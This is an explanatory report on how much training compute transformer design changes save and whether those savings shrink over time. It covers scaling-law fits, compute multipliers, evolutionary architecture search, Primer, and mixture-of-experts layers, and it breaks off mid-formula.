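# How much training compute design changes save in large language models, and whether the savings shrink over time

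## What it means for a design change to save training compute

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers first choose a design, which includes the layout of the network's computations (the architecture), the rule for adjusting the network as it learns (the optimizer), and a number of settings. They then train the network on a large body of text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A design change saves training compute if it lets a model reach the same quality with fewer operations. Since the transformer architecture appeared in 2017, researchers have reported many such changes, from new optimizers to new ways of connecting layers. They disagree about how large the savings are and whether they are shrinking, partly because "saving compute" and "shrinking" can each be measured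 in several ways.

### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an early OpenAI study of how models improve with size, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position in a text, the model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts the parameters, the numbers stored inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next.

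The loss is the model's average error at this task. At each position, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and researchers average it over a large sample of text kept out of training. The unit is the nat, and lower is better. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. A loss of 2.90 corresponds to a typical probability of 5.5% for the correct token, and a loss of 2.88 to 5.6%.

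Training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is roughly six times the number of parameters N times the number of training tokens D, or C ≈ 6ND. To make a prediction, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which takes about 2N operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes about another 4N. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which by this formula took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

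The formula is an approximation, and researchers apply it differently. One difference is whether they count the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan's group left the table's parameters out of N, while Hoffmann's group included them. The choice matters most for small models. The smallest test model in *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) has 52 million parameters with the table and 19 million without it, while the largest has 2.52 billion and 2.36 billion. Counting the table therefore multiplies the estimated compute by 2.7 for the smallest model and 1.07 for the largest, which is enough to change the slope of a curve of loss against compute.

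### The LSTM and the transformer

For most of the 2010s, the standard network for language modelling was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and summarises what it has read in two lists of numbers, the hidden state and the cell state. At each token it uses the new token and the previous hidden state to compute three gates, which are lists of values between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state to keep, the input gate sets how much new information to add, and the output gate sets how much of the cell state goes into the new hidden state, from which the network predicts the next token. The design has two drawbacks. The network must fit whatever it retains of a long text into states of fixed size, and it cannot start computing one token until it has finished the previous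 one, so it makes poor use of parallel hardware.

The transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, does away with the token-by-token chain. It is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The attention layer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the corresponding values. Each token can therefore draw directly on any earlier token, however far back. The feed-forward layer then processes each token's vector separately. It expands the vector, classically to four times its width, applies a simple nonlinear function and shrinks the vector back. With that fourfold expansion, the feed-forward layers hold two thirds of the parameters. Normalization keeps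 training stable by rescaling the vectors to a standard size as they pass through the stack. Residual connections add each layer's output to a running state that passes on to later layers, so each layer adjusts the state instead of replacing it.

Designers have changed all of these parts. The base model behind Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) normalizes both the input and the output of each layer. Only one in six of its attention layers reaches further back than 512 tokens. Every second feed-forward layer is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only 8 of 512 parallel sub-networks. Developers can also save compute without changing the block, by using a better optimizer, dividing a fixed budget differently between parameters and tokens, or choosing better training text. Many published figures combine these sources of savings.

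### From a lower loss to a compute multiplier

To turn a difference in loss into a saving, researchers need to know how loss falls as compute grows. Hoffmann's group trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here E is the irreducible loss, the floor that remains because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for having a finite amount of training text. With a fixed budget, more parameters mean fewer tokens, so at every budget one split gives the lowest loss. Along these best splits both penalties shrink at the same rate, as compute to the power −αβ/(α+β). The fitted values α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 make that power −0.154. The two penalties then merge into one, and the result is a scaling law in compute alone, here in the form that Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026),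 in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, use:

L(C) = E + A(C/C₀)^(−γ)

C₀ is a reference amount of compute, A is the excess loss (the part above the floor) at that amount, and γ is the scaling exponent, which sets how fast the excess loss falls. Solving for C gives the compute that a design needs to reach a chosen loss ℓ:

C(ℓ) = C₀ · (A/(ℓ − E))^(1/γ)

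An old design has values A₁ and γ₁, and a new one has A₂ and γ₂. Both have the same floor E, because it depends on the text, not the network. The compute multiplier is the compute the old design needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the new design needs to reach it. A multiplier of 1.25 means the old design needs 25% more compute to match the new one. Papers also call it compute-equivalent gain (CEG), efficiency gain or iso-loss speedup.

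If the exponents are equal, the term ℓ − E cancels and the multiplier is

(A₁/A₂)^(1/γ)

which is the same at every loss and every amount of compute. Such a change is scale-invariant. Equal exponents are an assumption that needs testing, and *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) states it openly as a hypothesis before deriving a constant multiplier for its own architecture. That derivation also splits the multiplier into two factors. One is the saving from doing fewer operations per token, and the other is the ratio of the coefficients in the law.

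If the exponents differ, the multiplier depends on scale. When the new design trains with compute C, it is

(A₁/A₂)^(1/γ₁) · (C/C₀)^(γ₂/γ₁ − 1)

If the new design's exponent is 10% larger, the multiplier grows by a factor of 10^0.1, about 1.26, with every tenfold increase in compute, and by about 3.2 over five such increases. Such a design can lose to the old one in small experiments and beat it in large ones. If the exponent is smaller, the multiplier shrinks with scale, and a change that helps a small model ends up harming a big one. Most changes seem to affect A and not γ, though researchers have measured a lower exponent for LSTMs than for transformers and, in 2026, reported designs that raise it further. A multiplier can also vary with scale for other reasons. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports a calculated multiplier of 1.75 at the size of GPT-2 (2019) and 4 at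 the size of PaLM (2022) for switching from the split between parameters and tokens that Kaplan's group had recommended to Hoffmann's, with no change to the network.

### A worked example

Suppose a new design lowers the loss from 2.90 to 2.88 at equal compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used a loss floor of 1.9 and measured an exponent of 0.093 for a modern transformer. With these values, the excess loss falls from 1.00 to 0.98, and the multiplier is (1.00/0.98)^(1/0.093), or about 1.24. The old design would need 24% more compute to match the new design's loss, which is only 0.02 nats lower. The multiplier is this large because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Doubling the old design's compute would only lower its loss from 2.90 to 2.84.

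The same two losses give other multipliers under other fits.

| Floor E | Exponent γ | Source of the values | Compute multiplier for 2.90 → 2.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.093 | Gundlach and colleagues | 1.24 |
| 1.9 | 0.154 | the same floor, exponent from Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.14 |
| 1.69 | 0.154 | Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.11 |
| 0 | 0.050 | Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted no floor | 1.15 |

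Since the saving ranges from 11% to 24% with no change in the measured losses, a multiplier is only as reliable as the curve used to calculate it. For small design changes, the error from the curve can be larger than the saving. Karypis's group modified rotary position encoding, the usual way of giving a transformer each token's position, so that the rotation speeds are learned in training. They trained the old and new designs at five sizes, and the losses differed by only 0.003 to 0.010 nats. They first estimated the old design's compute by drawing straight lines between its measured points, which gave a multiplier of 1.034 at the largest size. They then fitted a scaling law. Any floor between 0.3 and 1.0 matched the old design's five points to within 0.006 nats, yet across that range the multiplier at the largest size ran from 0.98 to 1.12. A value below 1 is impossible here, because the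 new design had the lower loss at every size. It appears because the fitted curve misses the old design's own results by about as much as the two designs differ.

Random variation between runs adds further error. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) put the variation in final loss between identical training runs at about 0.1%. At a loss of 2.90, that is 0.003 nats, or 3% of compute according to the first row of the table. A claimed saving of 3% from one pair of runs is therefore hard to distinguish from chance. Karypis and colleagues repeated two of their smaller sizes with three random seeds each, and the new version did better every time. Their 3.4% figure for the largest size comes from a single seed, so the consistent direction across sizes is better evidence than that figure.

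### Five ways to report a saving

The compute multiplier, which compares the compute two designs need to reach the same loss, is the most direct measure of savings, but a single multiplier holds for only one amount of compute. Microsoft AI states that the apparent benefit of new designs and datasets often diminishes as the compute budget grows, so it tests each change on a series of increasingly large models before adopting it. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a public platform for testing architectures, compares every proposal with its baseline at five budgets between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP. It also requires both to use the same training text and tokenizer, because losses measured on different text or tokens are not comparable. Careless tuning can also distort the result. When Chen and colleagues trained one of their new designs with settings tuned for a standard transformer,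 its advantage in the exponent disappeared. Conversely, comparing a carefully tuned new design with a poorly tuned old one shows a saving that does not exist.

Experiments directly measure loss at equal compute. This measure makes savings look trivial, as the worked example shows, and readers need a floor and an exponent to convert it into a compute saving. The result also depends on when loss is measured. Developers lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, towards the end of training. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of two designs can reverse while this happens, so they compare only finished runs. Some papers hold the number of parameters and tokens equal rather than compute, which overstates the benefit of any design that uses each parameter more than once. For example, applying the same layers twice adds no parameters but takes more compute to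 train.

Benchmark scores, the share of test questions a model answers correctly, are closer than loss to what users care about, but many things besides the design affect them. Chen's group used about one twentieth of the compute of a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to train a 7.4-billion-parameter model that matched its score on a set of language tasks called CORE. The design accounts for a factor of 1.8, measured at that size against a standard transformer trained on the same text with an equally careful recipe. The remaining factor of about ten reflects better training text, other changes since 2020, and the fact that the GPT-3 score was an estimate from a separate evaluation. Microsoft AI found that test questions leak into training text, often through copies on the code-sharing site GitHub, and that details such as the required answer format can shift scores,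 so its developers mostly rely on loss on private test sets.

Wall-clock time is what the developer waits and pays for, but it depends on how well the software is optimized as well as on the design. Microsoft AI compared its own layout, which alternates mixture-of-experts layers with ordinary ones, against a common alternative with a mixture of experts in every layer. The alternative scored 1.03 in FLOP, slightly better than Microsoft AI's layout, but 0.82 in training time, clearly worse, because the hardware ran it less efficiently. The company normally counts FLOP, on the grounds that engineers have spent years speeding up established designs and a new one should not be penalized for less optimized code. But a FLOP count misses improvements such as Flash Attention, which shortens training without removing any operations.

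Price, usually the price per token for using a finished model, depends on hardware costs and profit margins as well as design. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses falling prices as one of its measures of efficiency, and has to remove the contribution of better hardware first. Price also reflects what it takes to run a model, not to train it, and one can fall while the other rises. Microsoft AI tests architectures at 100 to 200 training tokens per active parameter, close to the ratio that minimises training compute, but trains its main models at 500 to 1,000. It uses the extra training compute to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

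### What "the gains are shrinking" can mean

People who say the gains from better designs are shrinking may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The claim that savings shrink over time may mean that each new change saves less than earlier ones did. A typical multiplier might have fallen from 1.4 to 1.05, for example. To test this, researchers have to compare old and new changes at the same amount of compute, because a single change's multiplier can also fall as models grow, regardless of the year. The multiplier for learned rotation speeds fell from about 1.07 at the smallest size to between 1.03 and 1.04 at the larger ones.

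Each design change could save less than earlier ones while the total saving per year holds steady, as long as there are enough changes. Ten changes with a multiplier of 1.07 each make a combined multiplier of almost 2, provided that they do not overlap. The total also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that when a saving grows with scale, the same series of models can appear to improve quickly against an old baseline and not at all against a recent one.

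Others mean that design accounts for a smaller share of progress than it used to, relative to growth in compute. The research group Epoch AI treats a saving as a shift of the whole curve of capability against compute. It multiplies the compute actually used by the efficiency gain from better designs to get "effective compute", the amount the old design would have needed. Suppose better designs double efficiency every year. If training budgets also double, design contributes half of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms. If budgets instead grow by a factor of 4.1 a year, the historical rate that Gundlach's group cites for notable models, design's share drops to a third, even though designs are improving as fast as before.

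Finally, the claim that savings shrink may mean that each saving takes more research effort to find. This can be true even when yearly savings stay constant, if the number of people looking for them grows. The size of the decline depends on how effort is counted. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives growth of about 23% a year for research and engineering staff across the sector, and quotes an estimate of roughly 140% a year for the headcount of AI laboratories. If yearly savings are constant, the saving per person falls by 19% a year using the first figure and by 58% using the second. If the compute that researchers spend on experiments also counts as effort, the paper's weights make total effort grow about threefold a year, and the saving per unit of effort falls by about two thirds a year.

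## 2017 to 2021: the transformer, evolutionary search and the first large re-test

Most savings reported since 2017 are measured against some version of the transformer, so the record starts with the transformer outperforming recurrent networks such as the LSTM. Over the next four years, one group at Google used automated search to try to improve the design, and another tested dozens of published improvements side by side and found that few worked outside the code in which they were developed.

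### How the transformer displaced recurrent networks

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The model's encoder processes the source sentence, and its decoder produces the translation token by token, using the encoder's output. Most large language models today keep only the decoder.

The standard score for translation is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures overlap with human translations. On English to German, the best earlier system scored 26.4 after about 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP of training. It was an ensemble, meaning several separately trained networks whose predictions are combined. The smaller of the two transformers scored 27.3 after 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, about 23 times less, and the larger one scored 28.4 after 2.3 × 10^19. The gap is narrower against single networks. The best earlier one scored 26.0 after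 2.0 × 10^19 FLOP, about six times the compute of the small transformer. These ratios are not compute multipliers in the strict sense, because the systems reached different scores. The operation counts are also rough, since the team estimated them from training time and chip speed. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, later measured the chips' actual speed and put the larger transformer's training at 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP, 30% lower.

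One reason the transformer trains efficiently is parallel computation. An LSTM processes a text one token at a time, so developers can use a chip fully only by processing many texts at once, and memory limits how many. A transformer layer processes all the tokens of a text together, in a number of sequential steps that does not grow with the text's length. This parallelism saves time and hardware but leaves the number of operations unchanged, so the savings do not appear in a FLOP count. It did make much larger training runs practical.

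The other reason is direct access to distant tokens, which does affect the loss reached with a given number of operations. In an LSTM, information from the first token of a text reaches the 500th only if it is preserved through 499 updates of the network's state, and the training signal for keeping it must pass back through the same updates. In a transformer, one attention step connects the two tokens.

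Attention compares every token with every other, so for n tokens with vectors of length d, an attention layer takes on the order of n²d operations, while a recurrent layer takes on the order of nd². With d = 512, as in the smaller transformer, attention needs about a fifth as many operations as recurrence for a sentence of 100 tokens, the same number at 512 tokens, and more beyond that.

Other developers quickly adopted the transformer, based on results like those above. OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT, both from 2018, and Google's T5, from 2019, all used the 2017 architecture with only slight changes. Researchers did not measure how much compute the switch from LSTMs saves in language modelling until 2025, when they found that the saving grows with scale.

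### Evolutionary search and the Evolved Transformer

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) used evolutionary search to look for a better architecture than the original transformer, which people had designed by hand. The search program writes each architecture as a list of settings, makes altered copies of the lists that do well and discards those that do badly.

So's team built each model from 14 blocks, six for the encoder and eight for the decoder. Each block transforms two earlier results and combines them. A block has eleven settings, five for each input and one for how to combine the transformed results. The five settings are which earlier result to use, how to normalize it, the layer type, the output width and the nonlinear function. Two further settings fix how often the encoder and decoder blocks repeat, for a total of 156. The search space is the set of all architectures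 these settings can describe, about 7 × 10^115.

Almost all of them are useless, so the team put the original transformer into the starting population. In trial searches that used equal compute, those that started from the transformer ended with an average perplexity of 4.50 (perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better). Those that started from random architectures ended at 5.23, worse than the unmodified transformer's 4.75.

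The search then repeats a cycle of selection and mutation on a population of 100 architectures. The program draws 30 at random and takes the best as the parent. It copies the parent's settings and changes each one with a probability of 2.5%, which makes about four changes per copy. It trains this copy, the child, and scores it on held-out text. It then draws another 30 and replaces the worst of them with the child.

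Scoring is the step that takes the most compute. Full training on the English–German task took 10 hours on one of Google's TPU v2 chips, so scoring 15,000 candidates that way would have taken a single chip 17 years. The usual remedy is a proxy, a faster test that ranks candidates in roughly the same order, such as training on part of the data or stopping early. The team tried both and found neither reliable enough, so they varied the training time by candidate. At first every candidate trained for 60,000 steps, a fifth of a full run. After 5,000 candidates, the team set the population's average score as a hurdle, and only candidates that cleared it trained for another 60,000 steps. After 5,000 more, they added a second hurdle, and candidates that cleared it trained for a further 120,000. More than 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates never passed the first hurdle, which cut the total from 3.6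 billion training steps to 979 million. The team then trained the best 20 in full and kept the winner. This method can discard a design that learns slowly at first but finishes well, a risk the team accepted because the savings let them test more candidates.

The winner, called the Evolved Transformer, has wide convolutions in the lower part of each block and is nearly identical to the transformer in the upper part. A convolution computes each token's output from a fixed window of neighbouring tokens, using the same learned weights at every position. The Evolved Transformer exceeded the large transformer's translation score with 37.6% fewer parameters. Patterson and colleagues measured that this took 1.03 × 10^19 FLOP, compared with 1.61 × 10^19 for the large transformer, a multiplier of 1.6. Training time fell by a factor of only 1.1 on GPUs and 1.3 on TPUs, because the chips performed fewer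 operations per second on the new design.

The Evolved Transformer's lead shrank as models grew, from 0.7 BLEU at 7 million parameters to 0.4 at 125 million and 0.2 at 210 million. David So's team suspected that the largest models were overfitting, meaning they had learned peculiarities of the training text that do not carry over to new text. When the team also adjusted the depth of both designs, the lead at the largest size was 0.3.

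The search took 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP and 7.5 megawatt-hours of electricity, according to Patterson's group. An earlier outside estimate of its carbon emissions was 88 times too high, mainly because it assumed that every candidate was a full-sized model. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the price of the search at up to $150,000. The search used about 180 times as much compute as training the large transformer once. At the saving measured for that model, recovering this compute would take about 500 training runs, or a few runs of a much larger model. Google used the design in a larger model, the chatbot Meena, which had 2.6 billion parameters and took 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Patterson's group calculated that using the design for Meena saved 15 times the emissions of the search. Their figures imply that an ordinary transformer would have needed about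 1.5 times as much energy as Meena, but So's own later measurements cast doubt on a saving of that size.

### The re-test of 2021

By early 2021, researchers had proposed dozens of changes to the transformer, but the most widely used models had adopted hardly any of them. In a Google study, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang et al. (2021) investigated why. The 2017 design might have been close to perfect, or the published improvements might have worked only in the particular settings where their inventors had tested them.

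The team re-implemented the changes in a single codebase, the one behind T5, and compared each with the same baseline, an encoder–decoder transformer with 223 million parameters, about the size of T5-Base. The baseline already included two adjustments later than the original transformer: normalization before each layer instead of after it, and a newer way of encoding position. Each variant had roughly the same number of parameters or operations as the baseline, with a few exceptions, and nearly all used the same training settings. The models first learned to fill in deleted stretches of web text, over 524,288 steps of 65,536 tokens each. The team then trained them further on language understanding, summarization and question answering, and trained separate copies from scratch on English–German translation. To see how much results vary by chance, they ran the first eighth of pretraining five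 times for each variant.

Their results cover 51 variants, counting combinations separately. The baseline finished with a loss of 1.838. Fifteen variants finished lower, and only eight of those by more than 0.02. For comparison, the baseline's loss varied by about 0.005 between repeated runs. The variants that helped fell into three groups:

- Small changes, above all gated linear units in the feed-forward layer. A gated unit computes two versions of the layer's intermediate vector and multiplies them together, so that one controls how much of the other passes through. The best version, SwiGLU, lowered the loss to 1.789 with no extra parameters or operations. RMS normalization, a simplified form of the usual normalization, lowered it to 1.821 and ran slightly faster.
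- Changes that added parameters or made the model slower. The Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts with 1.1 billion parameters in total, had the lowest loss of all at 1.758.
- Changes that had originated in the same codebase, including the mixture-of-experts designs and two versions of the Synthesizer, which supplements attention with weights that do not come from comparing tokens.

Most of the other changes had no effect or made results worse, including the Evolved Transformer. Its loss was 1.863, worse than the baseline's, and it completed 12% fewer steps per second despite using 11% fewer operations per step. On English–German translation, the task used to select it in the search, it scored 26.58 BLEU, compared with 26.62 for the baseline.

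The team considered several possible explanations. An unusual codebase seemed unlikely, since one of the transformer's inventors had written it and it had produced several leading results. To check for errors in the re-implementations, the team wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was correct. Untuned settings might also have handicapped the new designs, so the team tried 25 configurations of one of them, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly. Only two beat the team's first attempt, and the better of these still had a higher loss than the baseline at the same point, 2.265 compared with 2.182. The team concluded that the most plausible explanation was that gains from architecture often depend on implementation details and do not carry over to other code and tasks.

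This is an argument by elimination. The team did not identify which details were responsible, and it ruled out some explanations on weak evidence. It tuned one design, which is little evidence about the other 50, and half the inventors it wrote to did not reply. The team defended the fixed settings by arguing that a useful improvement should not need special tuning, but settings tuned for a standard transformer can hide a real advantage, as they did for Chen's group. The study also covers a single model size, so it could not detect a change that helps only at larger scale.

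Still, the paper gave good reason to think that the 2017 design was hard to beat and that a few small changes, mainly gating and RMS normalization, provided most of the gains available without using more compute. A 2026 repeat of the experiment led to a different conclusion.

### Primer

Seven months after the re-test, So, Mańke and colleagues (2021) reported in *Primer* savings of up to 4.2 times from a second evolutionary search. They had changed both the designs the search could build and the measure it used to score them.

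The 2019 search could only rearrange ready-made layers such as attention. The new search edited the code of a decoder block, a list of basic operations such as add, multiply, exponentiate and convolve. A mutation could insert or delete an instruction, swap two instructions or change one of the values they use. With so few restrictions, 78% of random programs as long as the transformer's broke down numerically within five minutes of training, so the search again started from copies of the transformer.

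The 2019 search had compared candidates after equal numbers of training steps, which favours designs that learn a lot per step even if each step is slow. In 2021, the team gave every candidate the same amount of chip time, so a change that doubled the time per step would still win if it cut the number of steps by two thirds. The aim was to find the design with the lowest perplexity on LM1B, a standard collection of news sentences, after 24 hours of training on one TPU v2 chip. The team used seven-hour runs as a proxy for the full day and stopped the worse half of the candidates at each of a series of checks, which reduced the average run to 1.1 hours. The program tried about 25,000 candidates, and the team retrained the best 100. The whole search took 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP, somewhat less than the 2019 search.

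The same paper shows why the new objective mattered. Trained as a 110-million-parameter language model on C4, a large collection of web text, the Evolved Transformer learned more per step than the original transformer but ran so much more slowly that its multiplier was between 0.89 and 0.98, meaning it needed more compute than the original. The model was much smaller than Meena and trained on different text, so the result does not settle how much compute Meena saved, but it makes the assumed factor of 1.5 hard to rely on.

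#### The two main changes

The winning program differed from the transformer in many ways, some of them pointless, such as multiplying a state by −1.12. To find out which differences mattered, the team tested each one in two codebases by adding it to a plain transformer and removing it from Primer. Two of the differences helped consistently at every size.

The first is squared ReLU. In the original transformer, the feed-forward layer applies the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Primer squares the result:

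f(x) = max(0, x)²

*Deriving Activation Functions Using Integration* (2024) suggests that squared ReLU helps because its slope keeps growing with x, while the slopes of the common alternatives level off, so large values have a stronger influence on learning. So's team noted that squared ReLU resembles a gated unit, which multiplies two different projections of the same vector. Squared ReLU in effect uses the same projection twice, which makes it simpler and saves parameters.

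The second change is a convolution in attention. After the network computes the queries, keys and values, Primer replaces each number in them with a weighted sum of that number and the corresponding numbers for the two preceding tokens. The weights are learned, and each position in the vector has its own set of three. Attention then compares short stretches of text instead of single tokens. Both changes make each training step slower but save compute overall because the model needs far fewer steps.

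#### How large the savings were

The team measured savings as compute multipliers, counted in chip time instead of FLOP. Their two main baselines were the original transformer and Transformer++, which used SwiGLU and RMS normalization, two changes that had done well in the re-test. The last column of the table is calculated from their published figures.

| Parameters and training text | Saving over the original transformer | Saving over Transformer++ |
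|---|---|---|
| 35 million, LM1B, first codebase | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 35 million, LM1B, T5 codebase | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 110 million, C4, 1 million steps | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 110 million, books, 1 million steps | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 537 million, C4 | 4.2 | 1.2 to 2.0 |
| 1.9 billion, Google's own text | 3 (baseline with a newer activation function) | not tested |

The 4.2 figure became the best known. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), a Google paper, lists it as the step from the original transformer to the best model of 2021, after a factor of about 1.3 for the Evolved Transformer. The 4.2 figure overstates what the search contributed, for two reasons.

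Most of the saving was available without Primer. At 537 million parameters, the original transformer took 15,700 chip-hours to reach its final loss. Transformer++ reached the same loss in 4,600 chip-hours and Primer in 3,800. SwiGLU and RMS normalization, the human-designed changes in Transformer++, save a factor of 3.4, and Primer saves a further factor of 1.2. Primer's advantage is larger at a lower target loss, and it needs half as much compute as Transformer++ to match the final loss of Transformer++.

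The team also trained its models for unusually long, copying T5's published schedule, which put about a trillion tokens through a model with 537 million parameters, or almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla, which split its compute near-optimally between parameters and tokens, used 20. By the end of the T5 schedule, a small model's loss has almost stopped falling, and the baseline needs much more compute to lower it by the last few hundredths of a nat. So's team acknowledged that anyone can inflate a saving by giving the baseline more compute than it can use, and said they had followed T5 to compare against a published configuration.

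They also ran the fairer comparison. They trained models of 23 to 385 million parameters and looked at the best size for each budget. On a logarithmic plot of loss against compute, the lines for the different designs were roughly parallel, so Primer's multiplier b is about constant and the change is scale-invariant. The team's statement that Primer's gains "increase as compute scale grows" is compatible with this, because it concerns the number of operations saved when the old design needs c:

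s = c(1 − 1/b)

If b stays at 2, the saving is always half of c, so it grows only when c does. The multiplier b rises only if model size stays fixed while training gets longer, as happened in the 537-million-parameter test.

At 1.9 billion parameters, the team tested whether Primer's lower loss led to better performance on 27 tasks, giving each model one example of a task before scoring its answers. Primer, trained with a third of the baseline's compute, did better on five tasks, worse on one and about equally well on 21. That training run alone saved about nine times the compute used in the search.

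#### Primer against the re-test

Primer partly addresses the objection that gains do not transfer. It beat the original transformer in every test, across three codebases, several types of chip and several bodies of text, with settings tuned for the original. The recommended version also leaves out changes that helped only in the codebase where the search took place. However, all three codebases were Google's, and the saving over Transformer++ ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.0 depending on code, text and training length.

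The most direct test is in Primer's appendix, where the team repeated the set-up that Fedus and colleagues had used. The original transformer reached a loss of 1.838, Transformer++ 1.792, and a version with Primer's two changes in the decoder 1.787. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, and the team ran each only once. The Primer version was ahead on one follow-up task, behind on another and level on the third. The team suggested that models which fill in gaps and models which predict the next token benefit from different designs. That may be right, and the gain over a good baseline did depend on the task, as expected from the re-test.

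Of Primer's two changes, squared ReLU seems to have been adopted more widely than the convolution in attention. According to *BitSparse* (2026), NVIDIA's Nemotron models use squared ReLU, as does Modded-NanoGPT, a public effort to train a small language model as fast as possible. *Q-Sparse* (2024) combines it with a gated unit.

Recent results again cast doubt on squared ReLU as the best choice. So's team had found it better than SwiGLU in their own comparison on C4. In *Training nGPT*, Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) compared the two in variants of the Nemotron 3 architecture with 1 to 30 billion parameters. SwiGLU had the lower loss at all six sizes, and its lead in training loss grew from 0.4% at the smallest to 1.0% at the largest. They estimate that SwiGLU speeds up pretraining by 20–25%, or 15–20% after allowing for it running up to 5% slower. They tested it only in nGPT, a recipe that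 keeps the network's vectors at a fixed length, so the ranking may differ in an ordinary transformer.

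## 2019 to 2026: mixture of experts and cheaper attention

Most of the designs covered so far use every parameter for every token. A mixture of experts saves compute by skipping most of the feed-forward layer for each token, while newer forms of attention skip comparisons between tokens or need less memory. Most estimates of the training saving from mixture of experts are roughly 2 to 3 times, though a few are far higher. The attention changes are harder to assess because many of them reduce memory use or running time but barely change the number of operations.

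### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

In an ordinary transformer, which researchers call dense, every token passes through the whole feed-forward layer. A mixture-of-experts layer holds many separate feed-forward networks, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The router multiplies the token's vector x by a learned matrix W, which gives one score per expert, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

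p_i(x) = exp(h_i) / Σ_j exp(h_j), where h = Wx

The layer runs only the k experts with the highest weights and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight. Because the weights scale the outputs, training can adjust the router's W to favour the experts that lower the loss.

The operations per token therefore depend on k and the size of an expert, while the number of stored parameters also depends on how many experts there are. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Ling-mini-beta, a test model whose mixture layers each have 384 experts to choose from and one shared expert that processes every token. A token uses 12 of the 384 plus the shared one, or 3.4% of the layer. Only 0.85 billion of the model's 17.5 billion stored parameters are active for any one token. Doubling the number of experts would nearly double the stored parameters but add only the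 few operations needed to score the extra experts. In the formula C ≈ 6ND, N has to be the number of active parameters.

Routers tend to overuse some experts, which leaves others idle and slows the chips that hold the overused ones. Early designs gave each expert a fixed capacity, and tokens beyond it skipped the layer through the residual connection. These designs also penalized uneven routing in the loss. The Chinese AI laboratory DeepSeek and others have since replaced the penalty with a small bias for each expert, which rises when the expert gets too few tokens and falls when it gets too many.

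### Savings claimed since 2021

Researchers placed experts between LSTM layers in 2017 and later used them in translation models. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) simplified the design by sending each token to a single expert. A 64-expert version of the dense T5-Base, with the same number of operations per token, needed 60,000 training steps to reach the loss that T5-Base reached after 450,000, and it took one seventh of the time.

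The factor of 7 depends on the choice of baseline. The team trained until returns diminished, so by the end T5-Base was barely improving, much like the small baseline behind Primer's figure of 4.2. T5-Large, a dense model that uses 3.5 times as many operations per token, makes better use of a long training run, and the 64-expert model was only 2.5 times faster than T5-Large. In another timed test, T5-Large took 131 hours to reach a set loss and a version with 128 experts took 63, a factor of 2.1. Judging by the published speeds, both models saw about the same number of training examples, so the FLOP saving was a factor of about 3.4. The mixture-of-experts design lost some of this saving to routing and to moving tokens between chips. It processed 1,000 examples per second, while T5-Base processed 1,600 using the same number of operations per example.

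Adding experts also helped less and less. Raising the total parameter count from 223 million to 1.1 billion lowered the loss by 0.131 nats, but going from 7.4 billion to 14.7 billion lowered it by only 0.005.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, arrived at much larger savings. They varied the size of the experts, which earlier designs had usually made as large as an ordinary feed-forward layer. Their granularity G is the number of smaller experts into which they split each full-sized one. A token then visits G small experts instead of one large one, so the active parameters stay the same, but the router can choose a more specific combination. The team ran more than 100 experiments and fitted

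L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

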